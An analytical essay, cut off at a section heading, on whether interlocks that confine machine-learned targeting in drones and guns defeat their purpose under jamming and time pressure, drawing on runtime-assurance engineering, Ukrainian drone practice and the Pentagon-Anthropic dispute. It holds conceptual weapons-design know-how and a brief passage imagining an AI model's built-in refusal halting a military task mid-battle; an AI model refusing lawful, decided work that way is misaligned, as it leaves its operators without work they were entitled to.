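# Does confining machine-learned targeting defeat its purpose under jamming and time pressure?

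## What confining a learned component means in a weapon

Software has aimed and steered weapons for decades. Some of it now learns its behaviour from data. Engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, adjust its internal numbers until it picks out vehicles reliably, and install it on a drone or a gun. Such software is a learned component. It can spot a half-hidden tank that no programmer could describe in rules, but nobody can tell from its numbers how it will respond to a scene unlike those in its training data.

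Confinement is a way to use a learned component without trusting it. The component may find and follow targets and propose an attack, but it cannot cause one unless an interlock permits it. An interlock is a simple, fixed mechanism that blocks firing unless a stated condition holds, whatever the learned component proposes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the everyday example of a lift, which cannot move while its doors are open or open them while it is moving.

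Whether confining a learned component works in war is disputed. The dispute is about the engagement decision, the choice to use force against a particular target at a particular moment. Critics hold that machine learning matters most for this decision, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the human operator and some threats arrive too fast to consult one. Testing that claim requires separating an attack into its tasks, because a learned component can perform most of them without making the engagement decision.

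### Seven steps from detection to impact

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers about how attacks work in practice. Its report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes a mission using the VGI-9, a widely used guidance module. Someone must first enter a PIN to enable the targeting function. The pilot flies the drone to the area by live video, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. Onboard software then flies the final approach, though the pilot can still adjust the drone's path slightly if the link holds.

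A fuller sequence has seven steps. Some weapons combine steps or take them in a different order. Some munitions, for example, are launched before anyone has detected anything.

| Step | What a learned component may do | What an interlock may block |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Mark something in the sensor data as worth attention | Usually nothing, since a detection harms nobody |
| Classify | Label it as a tank, a person, a building | Usually nothing, though a wrong label can mislead the person who approves |
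| Select | Rank the candidates and propose one | Any candidate outside a permitted area |
| Authorise | Nothing, under confinement | Any attack that lacks a person's approval or fails a preset condition |
| Arm | Nothing | A live warhead too close to the launcher |
| Fire | Work out aim and timing | Release while any condition remains unmet |
| Guide to impact | Follow the object and correct the flight path | Continuing after a time or area limit has run out |

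People often select a target and authorise the attack in a single action. The VGI-9 pilot who sees a truck and switches on the lock does both at once. On the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, the two steps are separate. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites an interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the drone identifies a potential target and the operator then makes the final decision to engage or abort. Confinement depends on keeping these steps separate, so that software can do everything up to and including selection but something other than the software has to authorise the attack.

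Firing also differs between weapons. An interlock on a gun can do little once the round has left the barrel. For a one-way attack drone, firing means committing to the final dive, and for some seconds afterwards an onboard mechanism could in principle still break off the attack.

The PIN on the VGI-9 is also an interlock. It prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function, but once the crew has entered the code, it does not limit what they attack or when. A weapon can have several interlocks without any that affect the engagement decision.

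### The engineering pattern behind it

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have a well-developed form of confinement called runtime assurance. Its best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes in three parts. An advanced controller, which nobody has fully verified, runs the machine in normal conditions because it performs best. A baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have certified in advance that it keeps the machine within a safe region. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region.

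The advanced controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as a standard case of runtime assurance, with the human pilot as the unverified component.

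The switching rule is short. Let *x* be the present state of the machine (its position, speed and so on), *u* the command that the advanced controller wants to send, and *F(x, u)* the state which that command would produce one time step later. Let *S* be the set of safe states and *b* the fallback command. Then:

command sent = *u*, if *F(x, u)* lies in *S*; otherwise *b*.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing *S*, which must contain only states from which the fallback still works. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but it can no longer stop in time. If the car is at distance *d* from the wall and its hardest braking counts as one unit of deceleration, its speed must be at most √(2*d*). Similarly, a weapon's interlock must cancel an attack while cancelling is still possible, before the round leaves the barrel or the drone comes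 too close to turn away.

The pattern suits learned components because the monitor does not depend on how the advanced controller works. Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change the controller. Such changes are common on the battlefield. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers frequently retrain their recognition models because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Evidence about last month's network may be little use for judging this month's, but retraining does not alter a mechanism that compares a clock with a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that contain today's large AI models, with a verified safe controller ready to take over from the learned one.

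They also warn that errors in perception carry over into the descriptions of the scene on which later checks rely. In a weapon, a rule such as "fire only at tanks" therefore fails as an interlock if the learned component identifies the tanks, because the component would be checking its own output. The condition has to be something that a simple mechanism can establish independently, such as elapsed time, distance flown or a person's key press. Confinement can thus keep a weapon inside its permitted hour and area, but it cannot establish whether the object attacked there was the right one.

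### When the fallback is to do nothing

A ground robot's safe fallback can be to stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so designers have it circle. When its battery runs low, the rover that Phan and colleagues studied turns back to the last power station it passed. The engineering literature on runtime assurance deals mainly with vehicles like these, but the idea carries over fairly easily to weapons, where the safe fallback is not to fire or, for a munition already in flight, to break off the attack.

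In one respect, this makes a weapon simpler than a car. A gun that holds its fire needs no backup controller, and there is hardly anything to verify. A drone that breaks off its attack is more complicated because it still has to go somewhere with a warhead on board and whatever battery it has left.

The harder problem is that a fallback can be safe for some people and dangerous for others. When Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up in time, the pilot and the people below both benefit. Holding fire prevents a wrong engagement, which is an attack on the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft, a civilian or a decoy. But if the object is a missile, holding fire may let it kill the crew of the ship the weapon is defending.

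In runtime assurance, a monitor raises a false alarm when it steps in without need, and makes a missed detection when it fails to step in when it should. On a weapon, a false alarm blocks a legitimate shot and a missed detection lets a wrong engagement through. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift designers can tolerate many false alarms from the doors because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. The designers of Auto GCAS could not tolerate many, since one pilot indicated during its development that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

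A drone that hunts supply trucks is closer to the lift, because a blocked shot wastes a sortie but there will usually be other trucks. An interlock's false alarms do the most harm in point defence, where a ship's last gun has no backup. Point defence weapons are short-range weapons that protect one ship or site against incoming missiles, shells or drones. Auto GCAS has an off switch, which helped to win pilots' trust, but the same switch on a weapon's interlock would end the confinement.

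### What each interlock needs in order to open

Some interlocks open only when a person approves. These are consent interlocks, and the Altius operator who must choose between engage and abort is a plain example: no answer, no attack. A consent interlock needs a person with time to decide and, if that person is somewhere else, a working link. The time in question is less than it looks. Suppose that a missile comes into view twenty seconds before impact, and that tracking it, turning the gun and shooting it down take fifteen. The decision time, what remains for approving the shot, is five seconds. (The numbers are invented; real ones vary a great deal.)

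Other interlocks are onboard, meaning the weapon checks them itself. An area limit might keep a drone from striking anything outside a box its crew drew on a map before launch. A time limit might stop a circling munition from attacking after half an hour. A speed limit might restrict a defensive gun to objects that approach faster than any helicopter can fly, and an arming limit might keep a warhead inert until it has travelled a set distance from the people who launched it. None of these needs a radio link, and the checks take almost no time.

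The two kinds therefore fail under different conditions. Jamming cuts off a distant operator but not a gunner connected by cable. Time pressure affects both people, but neither jamming nor time pressure has much effect on a clock or a distance counter.

An area limit needs no link to an operator, but it must establish the weapon's position, and the jamming that cuts radio links often blocks satellite navigation too. According to CSIS, Ukrainian long-range drones cope by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, using models trained to recognise geography. An area limit that takes its position from such a model again depends on a learned component. Zheng and colleagues advise that components openly report "unknown" when their readings become doubtful. In line with that advice, the interlock could instead stay closed whenever it has no trustworthy position, which would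 preserve the limit but allow jamming to stop the attack.

What enforces the limit also matters. The Ukrainian company ZIR offers a module that can search for and attack targets without communications, within a zone the crew specifies beforehand. The zone is an interlock if a separate, simple mechanism blocks every attack outside it. If the zone is only an instruction to the software that flies the mission, the limit depends on that software following it correctly.

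### A target that a person marked, or one that nobody did

A person can give consent early, while the link still works. With target lock, also called terminal guidance, the operator marks an object and the drone keeps flying at it even if the link then fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck in the video feed and flips a switch, and a red square closes around the truck. One algorithm follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who locks on from further away has already made the decision before the video cuts out.

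In onboard target selection, the weapon itself picks an object that no person has marked. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target to dive on), which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The evidence on such weapons is often unclear. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this.

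Just Security draws the line between the two by who selects the target, as does the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The hardware alone does not determine which side a weapon falls on. The Altius can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, and reportedly waits for an operator because its makers and users set it up that way. This leaves open whether the wait is enforced by a standing order or by an interlock, a mechanism that blocks firing. A crew can ignore an order more easily than it can bypass an interlock.

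Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, because a person selected the formation but the software would have to judge which tanks in the area belonged to it. Approval becomes outdated as the situation changes, and an onboard time limit is one way to stop a weapon from acting on old approval.

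A weapon can find and attack targets without machine learning. From the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. A radar emits a characteristic signal, which a receiver can compare with criteria that engineers wrote down. This rule-based automation can go badly wrong, but an engineer can inspect the rules and work out beforehand what will satisfy them. Inspecting a learned component reveals much less, because its criteria are encoded in trained numerical parameters.

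The older weapons can still show what happens to a consent interlock when a missile is seconds away, because an interlock needs the same time and the same link whatever software the weapon uses. They cannot show how often a neural network mistakes a minivan for an armoured car. Their record makes it possible to examine the critics' complaint with evidence, by asking which interlocks jamming and time pressure defeat and how much military value is lost when they do.

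## The case that confinement defeats the purpose

Critics of confinement have made their case piecemeal, in speeches, interviews, contract negotiations and a staff-college paper. Assembled into one argument, it has five premises:

1. The link between a weapon and its operator fails when it is most needed, because the enemy jams hardest around whatever it most wants to protect.
2. Some threats arrive faster than a person can judge them.
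3. One operator cannot approve the separate actions of many weapons.
4. An opponent that accepts no such limits gains whatever the limits cost.
5. Engineers can build navigation and tracking without machine learning, so what learning adds is the ability to recognise and choose targets.

On this argument, an armed force that bars a learned component from the engagement decision has paid for something it does not use.

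If jamming, speed and numbers really do make it impossible to get a person's approval, a consent interlock will sometimes block an engagement it should allow, and an opponent without one may gain an advantage. This is an objection only to requiring human approval. To support machine learning, the argument also needs its last premise, which the critics defend least.

### A link that fails at the wrong moment

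In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Russian Molniya attack drone that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Jamming can't break a control link that the drone doesn't have. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, a Romanian news report, quotes him: "Navigation, target identification and attack will become fully autonomous." He called the discovery a bad sign and told people that a drone detector would no longer save them. He was warning about Russian weapons and did not recommend that Ukraine copy them.

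Yaroslav Azhnyuk makes a similar but more hopeful forecast, though he has a commercial interest as the founder of The Fourth Law, which makes the target-lock module. In *The Fourth Law*, a profile by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, he says a fully autonomous drone will be "like a grenade" because any soldier with basic skills could use it under intense jamming. In the opinion piece *"Скайнет" по-українськи* ("Skynet, Ukrainian style"), Roman Yanenko writes that Ukrainians may hand lethal decisions to machines because they can no longer trust the link, not because they trust the machines.

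For this argument, when a link fails matters more than how often. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian weapons specialist, told the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier in *Системи мають бути простими, зрозумілими та стійкими* that onboard AI becomes critical on the last stretch of the flight, when jamming stops the operator from controlling the drone. By then the operator may already have marked the target, and a target lock can finish the attack. To show that confinement defeats the purpose, critics need cases where the link fails before anyone can choose a target.

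### Too fast to judge, too many to approve

Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, made the best-known statement about time at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted human supervision of the AI but thought that anyone who tried to intervene would lose. That kind of supervision is not a consent interlock, because the weapon does not wait for human approval.

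The premise has long been applied in missile defence, where two American air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, have fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle (Breaking Defense, 2024). Kendall's claim is much broader, and the experience he cites for it is narrower than it sounds. At a roundtable in July 2026, he recalled flying in an F-16 controlled by an AI, which he judged as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). Whenever the jet sank to its 10,000-foot floor, the AI pulled it back up and then resumed the manoeuvre. This is some evidence that software can fly a fighter very well, even while observing a fixed limit, but it is little evidence of whether software can judge when to shoot.

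General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, was more concerned with the number of decisions required. In 2021 he asked whether a person could make "100 individual engagement decisions" against a swarm of 100 drones, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*. Arithmetic supports his concern. If the swarm is within reach for *T* seconds and each approval takes *t* seconds, one person can approve at most *T*/*t* shots. With a minute available and three seconds per approval (also invented figures), one person could approve shots at no more than 20 of the 100 drones. Five operators could in principle cover the whole swarm if they divided it without overlap.

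The attacking side is short of pilots. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, most cheap drones need at least one operator each, and typically several people. An army that requires a person to steer or approve every drone can therefore send only as many drones as its crews can handle.

The case that confinement defeats the purpose assumes that each shot needs its own approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that waiting for a person to approve every intercept in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire. The system it describes still works within predefined rules of engagement. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, the commander of an Aegis warship selects a program for the expected threat rather than approving each intercept, so one human decision covers many shots.

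Murray's claim was fairly modest. Inside Defense quotes him as expecting "nuanced cases where humans just can't keep up", and he asked whether a human was even necessary when the target was a machine. That question is easier to answer for a swarm of drones than for a column of trucks carrying people.

### The Pentagon's ninety-second missile

The argument about time became a contract dispute when the Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. Anthropic used contract terms and safeguards in its models to bar their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). It justified the weapons restriction by saying that current AI is not reliable enough. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense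 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI vendors in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March.

Much of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a hypothetical missile attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a defence official instead describes a single intercontinental missile and a meeting in January. People on the Pentagon's side say Amodei answered that officials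 could call the company during the attack. Anthropic calls that account "patently false" and says that every draft contract it proposed allowed missile defence.

Michael's later account partly supports Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports on a podcast in which he described a case with only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic had offered an exception for that case and another for a drone swarm. But he objected to the whole approach, saying "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

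This may be the best argument the Pentagon produced, because it also applies to onboard interlocks, whose conditions someone has to write in advance. A minimum target speed that stops a gun from firing at helicopters will also stop it from firing at a slow attack drone its designers did not foresee.

Michael also feared a failure in the middle of a battle. Fortune (2026) quotes him imagining that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left American troops at risk. A chatbot's refusal can come from its training, and is then about as hard to predict as the rest of its behaviour. That is a good reason not to build a weapon that relies on such refusals, but a much weaker objection to a simple mechanism that the armed forces own and can test beforehand.

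Michael's examples favour his side. He considered automated missile defence low-risk because it would happen in space, where "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His other example was a laser that shoots down drones attacking a base while the soldiers sleep. In both, the weapon defends people against machines, whereas a drone searching a road for vehicles may find civilian ones.

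The Pentagon does not officially endorse the conclusion that confinement defeats the purpose. Its chief spokesman said in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, and a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But Pirate Wires (2026), which interviewed Michael, reported that the Pentagon did want autonomous weapons.

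### What an unrestrained opponent gains

*Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), an excerpt from Kendall's book, develops the argument about opponents. He writes that software that detects targets, infers what the enemy intends and plans engagements is in great demand, and that he has heard nobody object to automating everything except the engagement decision. A trigger, usually a digital switch, separates such a weapon from a fully autonomous one, and he calls that boundary "technically trivial". A government could cross it in secret, and only very intrusive inspections would reveal it. He expects that some states and groups "will not hesitate" to do so.

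Others share his view of the trend. LB.ua's October 2026 interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), "It is already impossible to stop the development", takes its headline from Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, goes further. It argues that an adversary may automate killing in order to act faster than American forces can react, which would leave the United States "no choice" but to do the same.

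There is already evidence that opponents will drop the limit. Ukrainian investigators say that Russian drones have selected targets without an operator's confirmation, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, which relays a New York Times report. The article also reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has spoken of testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea.

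The claim that the opponent gains by removing its interlocks is still an assumption. An army that removes them gets every shot they would have blocked, including the bad ones. If its software often picks decoys, burnt-out wrecks or its own side's trucks, the change could hurt the army more than it helps. Heins's calculation, which seems to show a gain, is an argument for using more drones. Thirteen drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, and three exploded when they hit the ground, so 1,300 drones with the same success rate would have produced 300 explosions. The calculation would hold equally well for drones flying to coordinates that a person had chosen the day before.

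### Why the conclusion depends on what learning adds

Even if human approval fails under jamming and time pressure, and the opponent benefits, a learned component need not take over the decision. The Harpy attacked radars without one, and automated air defence is older than today's neural networks. Critics who argue that a neural network must decide because no person can do so in time still have to show that only a learned system can make the decision.

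Opponents of confinement could argue that an engineer can write a rule for recognizing a radar's signal, or an object approaching at three times the speed of sound, but not a truck under a camouflage net. Older methods can bring a drone to the right area and keep it pointed at an object, but finding the truck requires machine learning. Opponents could conclude that if jamming has cut the drone's link to its operators by then, the drone must either attack based on its own recognition of the truck or leave that recognition unused.

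Several critics come close to making this case. Fedorov, while still defence minister, predicted in dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026) that cheap drones will "search for targets and destroy them". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* places the lethal decision in the software that assigns and selects targets, rather than in the drone that carries the warhead. Michael suggested that AI might tell a decoy from a real missile. At the July roundtable, Kendall said that once AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", commanders should let it decide, if they can be confident of that. Heins states the conclusion outright: the United States must accept "removing the human from the loop in order to realize the weapons' capabilities". None of these statements includes an argument that navigation and tracking can do without learning.

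Ukrainian practice already casts some doubt on that factual part of the premise. The Fourth Law's target lock and long-range drone navigation both rely on trained models. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point also compares camera images with a map to correct the final approach. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a human should still make the final decision.

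The rest of the premise is a judgement about value, since a confined component can still recognise and propose targets. In the US Army's Project Convergence trials, AI picked out potential targets in satellite images and sent the data to artillery in tens of seconds instead of the usual tens of minutes. A person approved each order before it reached the guns, according to Breaking Defense's account of Murray's remarks. The Army got most of the gain in speed with a consent interlock in place, but this depended on someone being available to approve the orders.

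A little algebra shows how much the conclusion requires. Let *N* be what a learned component is worth for navigation and tracking, *R* what it is worth for recognising and choosing targets, and *a* the share of attacks in which the interlocks open in time. Then:

value without confinement = *N* + *R*

value under confinement = *N* + *aR*

The component is "not used" only if both *N* and *a* are close to zero. If approval arrives in time for half the attacks, the buyer keeps half of *R* and all of *N*. A critic can fairly reply that the blocked attacks matter most and should count for more. But every wrong engagement reduces *R*, so the buyer loses less from confinement if the blocked attacks are also those the software is most likely to get wrong.

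*a* also depends on the interlock. Under heavy jamming, it may fall almost to zero for a consent interlock but stay high for one that enforces a time limit. Even Heins, who wants the human out of the loop, assumes that commanders will set "initial mission parameters". If a separate mechanism enforces those parameters, the weapon is still confined.

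## The case for confinement, and the view that it secures too little

Defenders of confinement can accept that links fail near the target and that nobody can assess a hundred drones in a minute. But they deny that a person must always decide at that moment. Onboard interlocks need neither a link nor much time, and a person can approve an attack before the link fails. The critics' objection then applies only to weapons that must choose among targets nobody has approved, in places nobody could mark out beforehand. Defenders think such cases account for a small part of the value of learned components.

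### Approving an attack early

Armed forces have used radar-hunting missiles, which rely on early approval, since the 1980s. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, described how one works to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot decides that a radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which then flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, all without supervision. Requiring a person's consent in the last seconds before impact would therefore hold drones to a stricter standard than these missiles. Horowitz also pointed out the weakness of early approval, which is that the radar might be on top of a school.

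Target lock follows the same order. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, called it "very useful" in August 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which cited his interview with Business Insider. It can help even without jamming, because the Hornet attack drone connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep final dive can break the antenna's contact with the satellite.

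Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of Russian drones choosing their own targets, unless he meant only Ukrainian systems. He was describing current practice and did not argue that it should continue.

A person can also approve a place instead of an object. An expert quoted by UNN expects the operator to guide a drone to the target's area, where it can search by itself if it loses contact. He worries about a drone flying 200 kilometres alone, because an error on the way could endanger Ukrainian troops or civilians. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a similar division of labour in a Swedish drone, which relied on a map drawn by a human.

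This is much weaker consent than marking a truck, because it covers everything the software might attack inside the area. How much that matters depends on what the area contains. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled near them in lorries. Ukraine says that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. An air base presumably contains few civilian objects that resemble a bomber, but the same permission on a public road would cover delivery vans.

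Some makers would rather lose the weapon than let it attack without a person's approval. The Latvian company Origin Robotics sells an interceptor drone, Blaze, that locks on to its target by itself but needs a person to confirm the attack. According to UNIAN, the drone destroys itself if the link breaks. The company has accepted that it will lose interceptors to jamming, and perhaps whatever they were defending.

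### What a confined component can still do

In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes the benefits of automation from those of removing the human. This distinction helps the defenders of confinement because much of the enthusiasm for machine learning in weapons concerns automation, which confinement allows.

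Ukrainian experience supports him so far. CSIS finds that AI significantly improves target recognition, tracking and navigation, but that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. According to UNIAN, Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's engagement cycle. The operator chooses the target and orders the attack, and the software carries out the remaining steps.

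The remaining 5 per cent may limit how many drones an army can use. If the figure measures working time, an operator who never rests can keep at most 1/0.05 = 20 interceptors busy. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law still hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's small attack drones "by a factor of 100", according to the Kyiv Independent. If people still had to approve attacks, reaching that number would require each drone to take up no more than 1 per cent of an operator's time. The defenders' claim about value is therefore strong for an army with enough operators but weaker for one without.

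### Scharre's case for combining people and machines

Scharre bases his case on the difficulty of judging who is an enemy, rather than of recognising objects. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he imagined a drone watching someone in a dark alley who is holding a long object. Engineers could collect images from many angles and in different light, and the software would probably become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake. It would be harder to tell whether the person with the rifle is an enemy fighter, because civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

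His general rule is to use AI where there is good data and a clear measure of success, and to be cautious where the answer depends on context. This is a reason to put an interlock between proposing an attack and authorising it. War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* adds that many decisions in war have no objectively right answer and depend on moral judgement, a reason that would remain even with better software.

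This partnership is called "centaur warfighting". Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, took the idea from a form of chess in which people and computers play on the same team. The analogy is weakest on time pressure, the critics' strongest objection, because a chess player usually has minutes to consider the computer's advice. A human partner also probably no longer adds much to the best chess programs. Sparrow and Henschke, writing in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, instead expect "minotaurs", teams in which an AI directs the people, and people in that position are poorly placed to act as a check on the AI.

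The rifle example also has little bearing on point defence. A missile diving at a ship needs little interpretation, and Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons might be fine in some settings. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that such weapons may work in uncluttered environments, such as at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground.

Ramos's own experience is awkward for his side. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person. A consent interlock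 would still have let the guns fire, because Ramos, who had to approve, was convinced.

### Wrong engagements as military losses

The moral case against killing the wrong people does not depend on who wins the war. Defenders of confinement also have a military argument, that an army weakens itself when it shoots down its own aircraft, which should persuade even a commander who cares only about winning. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine"), judges that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily.

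Scharre's version concerns how many errors happen at once. He warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) that, in the most extreme case, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Gizmodo also quotes his fear of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces because they share a flaw or because an enemy has hacked or manipulated them.

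Suppose that 100 weapons each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly unit in a given battle (an invented figure). The expected number of attacks is one, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the army will usually suffer none, one or two. If all 100 weapons run the same software and fail under the same conditions, there is a 99 per cent chance of no attacks and a 1 per cent chance of 100. An army can withstand occasional accidents much more easily than the loss of a brigade. Onboard limits on time and area reduce the worst case even if nobody has predicted the flaw.

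Losses of allies and trust are harder to count. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes about software that proposes targets to staff officers, but his reasoning also applies to weapons. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Even a lawful strike can split a coalition or lead local people to stop giving an army intelligence. A wrong engagement would presumably do both more easily. None of this shows that these losses outweigh those from shots an interlock blocks, because that comparison needs numbers for each kind of weapon.

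### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's objection also begins with military risk. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". It adds that even fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as taking humans out of the loop entirely and automating selecting and engaging targets, "may prove critical" for national defence. Anthropic refused to supply them because today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" and would put American troops and civilians at risk.

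This objection depends on the current state of the technology. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and if that work succeeded, his first reason would no longer hold. His second reason might still hold. Without proper oversight, he writes, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day, and they need guardrails "which don't exist today".

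He does not say what those guardrails would be. Clocks and area limits have long existed, so he presumably means something that could substitute for a soldier's judgement, which no simple interlock can do. The statement also includes no test results, and it came during a contract dispute. Its claim about reliability concerns large, general models like Claude. That claim has little bearing on the small tracking network in a $50 guidance module, and it does not count against letting a confined component propose targets.

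### When approval involves no judgement

A third group agrees with the critics that people are too slow but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air-defence systems, whose operators have gradually moved from controlling the weapon to watching it. These weapons already work within controlled parameters and usually have a human supervisor, but Bode and Watts argue that the supervisor's control can be meaningless because the system is too fast and complex for anyone to deliberate about a particular target. They describe the operators as "set up to fail".

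On their account, a person who controls an engagement must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. A consent interlock detects only a key press, so it cannot show whether the person met these requirements or simply trusted the screen.

Suppose that software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong, and that the operator rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones. The interlock then prevents 10*r* wrong attacks. An operator with two seconds for each proposal may approve them all, which makes *r* zero. In that case the interlock prevents none of the wrong attacks, but because it also blocks no legitimate ones, it has almost no drawback by the critics' measure.

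In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) applies the same argument to command software. A partly invented intelligence assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation that a person approves in seconds. People also tend to trust a computer's output more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias. More time would help only if the operator used it to look for mistakes.

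The objection also applies to early approval. A pilot who locks on to a truck has judged what the video showed at that moment, and a civilian car may stop beside the truck before the drone arrives. A commander who approves an area may never see the target. Bode and Watts consider what happens at the specific point of use decisive, so good decisions at the design stage cannot make up for a supervisor who is unable to judge. They want international law to require meaningful human control and to prohibit weapons that make it impossible. Hehir reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross and many civil society groups favour banning autonomous weapons that specifically target people.

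### What a limit is worth without the right target

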